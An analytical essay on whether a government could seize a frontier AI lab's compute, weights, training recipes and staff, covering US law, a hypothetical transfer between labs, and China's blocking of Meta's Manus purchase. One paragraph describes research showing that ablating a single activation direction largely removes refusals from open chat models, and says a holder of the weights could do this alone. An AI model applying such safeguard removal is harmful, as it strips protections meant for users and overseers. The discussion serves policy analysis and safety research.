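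The president's powers over exports are broader, but they only keep assets where they are. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* argues that the executive wouldn't need to ask Congress before stopping a lab from moving abroad. The executive could add items to the export-control list and use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act to block transactions in which a foreign country or person has an interest. Redwood Research thinks the Act could stop transfers of weights. A lab's lawyers would probably reply that the Act exempts "informational materials", and the courts have not settled whether weights qualify.

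Taking a lab's property outright would require an act of Congress. The Supreme Court established this in 1952, when it ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills on his own authority during the Korean War. The Defense Production Act once allowed some seizures, but Redwood Research notes that those sections have expired.

If Congress did authorise a seizure, the government would have to pay. *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) concerned a law that let the Environmental Protection Agency use one company's pesticide safety data to judge a competitor's application. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, and that the government owes compensation if it takes them. But Monsanto had a good claim only for data it submitted between 1972 and 1978, when the law promised to keep such data secret. The Court also refused to block the law's use of the data, because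 Monsanto could sue for money afterwards. A lab in the same position probably couldn't stop its secrets from reaching a rival.

The amount of compensation would be hard to settle. Courts generally measure it by what the owner loses, not by what the receiver gains. In a hypothetical case, exclusive use of a training recipe is worth $10 billion to its owner, and a copy is worth $3 billion to a rival with different systems. If the seizure destroyed the recipe's exclusive value, taxpayers would owe about $10 billion for a $3 billion benefit. Path dependence lowers the rival's gain but would not lower the compensation owed.

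### Why staff can leave

No statute could simply transfer the researchers. The Thirteenth Amendment bans involuntary servitude except as punishment for a crime, and the Supreme Court has struck down state laws that used criminal penalties to keep people in their jobs. Courts may award damages against an employee who breaks a contract, but they don't order the employee to do the work. Congress can draft people into the armed forces, and in 1946 President Truman asked for power to draft striking railway workers. The House of Representatives agreed, but the Senate did not.

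A government can compel people to talk more easily than to work. The Defense Production Act lets the president demand records and sworn testimony needed to administer the act. Questioning could in principle extract relational knowledge, such as why an engineer chose an odd threshold. But the questioner would have to know that the threshold mattered, a problem Collins calls mismatched salience. A resentful witness can also answer truthfully without volunteering anything.

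The state can also apply pressure indirectly. jhallard points out that many researchers hold work visas, so officials could speed up renewals for favoured labs and delay them for others. They could also require security clearances for some AI work and grant exemptions selectively. Such measures can steer researchers towards a lab but can't make them care whether it succeeds.

### What the essay expects a government to break

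jhallard sets the legal obstacles aside, on the assumption that a determined government will change the law, and describes six levers it could pull:

| Lever | What a government could do | Likely damage, according to jhallard |
|---|---|---|
| Physical capital | Redirect chips, power or a whole data centre | Ruined product plans |
| Digital capital | Order access to data, weights, distillation rights, training methods or evaluation tools | Lower company values, because these assets are no longer scarce |
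| Money | Offer subsidies, loan guarantees or legal protection | Slower work, because of audits and reporting |
| Governance | Install new directors or a new chief executive | Loss of the staff's goodwill |
| Talent | Steer visas and clearances | Loss of confidence among foreign researchers and investors |
| Regulation | Slow one lab's permits or tighten its export rules | A weaker target, with no direct gain for anyone else |

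The supply-chain designation and the June order are both forms of regulation. The government has not publicly tried to seize digital assets, so the essay's account of such a seizure is a forecast. jhallard expects seized assets to lose value through ageing, poor fit and resignations.

The essay's forecast that a model would quickly become outdated has the most support. In its hypothetical scenario, the dispute escalates and the Pentagon wins access to one model, but rivals overtake it within three months. Within a year, models that hobbyists can run at home may be better than it. The benchmark comparisons of open and closed models suggest a similar pace, although models that run on hobbyists' own computers may need more than a year to catch up.

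Microsoft's tests of different model layouts give some support to the forecast of poor fit. The essay's scenario about refusals is less convincing. In it, Claude refuses military work because of training that is "baked into the weights", so the Pentagon has to force Anthropic to produce a new version. Andy Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that removing one direction from the internal activations of 13 open chat models, with up to 72 billion weights, largely stopped them from refusing requests. This simple edit did little harm to their other abilities. An agency that held the weights could try it without the lab's help, though newer models may resist it better.

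The resignations are mostly conjecture. jhallard imagines staff working fewer late nights, so the compelled version takes twice as long as usual, and then three or four key people leaving within a month. In this scenario, reorganisation slows the remaining teams, investors grow nervous, and the government ends up controlling a lab that has fallen behind. jhallard makes clear that the numbers are invented.

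Two events make it plausible that some AI lab employees would resist a government seizure. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, and the board soon reinstated him. In March 2026, a group of OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to Clearinghouse's docket. If the government had ordered Anthropic to hand its methods to either company, some of the employees receiving them might have objected too, though signing a letter or a brief is much easier than resigning.

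### A hypothetical handover

Suppose Congress orders lab A to give everything it has to lab B. Both labs are American and already use Nvidia chips, and B is competent but behind A. A's managers obey, but its staff can still quit. No such order exists, and the table is a forecast.

| Asset | After a day | After a month | After a year | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | B has legal control, but A's programs are still running | B serves its own users from much of it | B uses all of it for training and inference | Strong for Nvidia chips: Colossus 1 |
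| Model weights | B has a complete copy | B runs the model with a few faults and uses it as a teacher | Free models have probably caught up | Strong: Kimi's hosts and benchmark records |
| Training recipe | B has the code, notes and logs | B's first trials work worse than A's did | B has adopted the parts that suit its own systems | Moderate: attempts to reproduce R1 |
| Data pipeline | B has most of the stored text | B trains on it, but A's suppliers and users have not moved | B has rebuilt the pipeline around its own sources | Moderate: Ai2's and Microsoft's reports |
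| Evaluation tools | B has every test | B knows where its own models are weak | Many tests have become too easy | Mostly judgement |
| People | B has nobody who has not agreed to come | Some of A's staff answer questions, and others are looking for jobs | Anything from most of the team to almost none of it | Weak: the known team moves were voluntary |

ByteDance's researchers needed eight weeks to get good results from DeepSeek's R1 paper. B would have A's code, including the kind of settings DeepSeek's paper left out, and could question anyone who stayed. B might need less time for a recipe of similar complexity, but a current frontier recipe is probably far more complicated than R1's.

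B would also have to decide whether to keep developing its own model or switch to A's, since it could not merge the two. Within days, it could start distilling A's model into its own, which would avoid part of the problem. B would then be much better off than before the order, even if it never understood why A's recipe worked.

Whether B could overtake A's likely next model is the least certain part. Meta's new group took a little over nine months to release its first model, with willing recruits and an enormous budget, so B could plausibly have a new model within the year. But A would have kept improving without the order. If A has lost its compute and half its staff, the government may have strengthened the second-place lab by crippling the leading one.

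### The case that seizure would work

A government that wants one capable model for one purpose may not need the next model, so a copy of the weights and a few good engineers might be enough. The weapons laboratories that installed OpenAI's o3 wanted a tool for their scientists, and the Pentagon ran Claude on classified systems that Anthropic couldn't access. jhallard concedes that armed forces often value reliability over the newest technology, except in fields such as cyberwarfare, where a small advantage may grow quickly.

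Staff may also cooperate. In December 1941, after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, an oil company and four rubber companies agreed to share patents and technical information on synthetic rubber under a US government programme. American factories made 231 tons of general-purpose synthetic rubber that year, and about 70,000 tons a month by 1945. Know-how can evidently move quickly between competitors when the people who have it want to share it. The rubber companies had an easier task in one respect, because they could all work towards the same standard product, while an AI lab's target changes every few months. But a war might persuade researchers to help a rival they would otherwise avoid.

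Researchers who refused would have few places to move the company. Redwood Research expects the government to block any relocation, and doubts that what people remember and know how to do would be enough to compete with the remaining American labs. If that is right, tacit knowledge matters less than jhallard's argument requires. This is a judgement, though, and Anthropic's founders are a counterexample, since they left OpenAI without its files and eventually overtook it. But they had American chips and investors, which emigrants would lose.

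Automation could weaken the staff's position further. jhallard contrasts a lab that relies on 200 irreplaceable researchers with one in which 15 executives oversee mostly automated research. Governments have long experience of pressuring executives through board seats, regulation and personal liability, so jhallard suggests that a state's most effective strategy may be to wait. Once research is mostly automated, B could also use A's own model to read and explain the logs of A's research agents. The wait might be long, though, if choosing what to research still takes human judgement.

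### China and Manus

China's government intervened in 2026 to stop technology from leaving the country. The case also shows how much of a transfer a state can reverse. It involved Manus, which makes an AI agent that does tasks such as research and building websites. Its founders started the company in China and moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. That December, Meta announced it was buying Manus, reportedly for more than $2 billion.

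In January 2026 China's commerce ministry said it would examine whether the sale complied with Chinese rules on technology exports and overseas investment. The Financial Times reported in March that the authorities had barred two of the founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, from leaving the country. On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission, which reviews foreign investment for security risks, prohibited the acquisition and required the parties to withdraw from it. Its one-sentence public notice gave no reasons.

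The order dealt with ownership. Meta could return the shares, the founders and investors could return the money, and Manus could operate separately again. Meta could also delete its copies of the code, although an outsider would struggle to confirm that none remained. But Manus's staff had reportedly begun working with Meta's before the order came, and no regulator could take back any design knowledge they had shared.

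It is unclear how much there was to forget. Manus had built its product on other companies' models, including Claude and Alibaba's Qwen, so it had no frontier weights or pre-training recipe to lose. Its know-how was in the software around those models, and Ji had published some of it. In July 2025 he wrote a long post on how Manus manages the text its agent keeps in view, and mentioned that the team had rebuilt its framework four times. Meta's engineers could read that post before the sale and still can.
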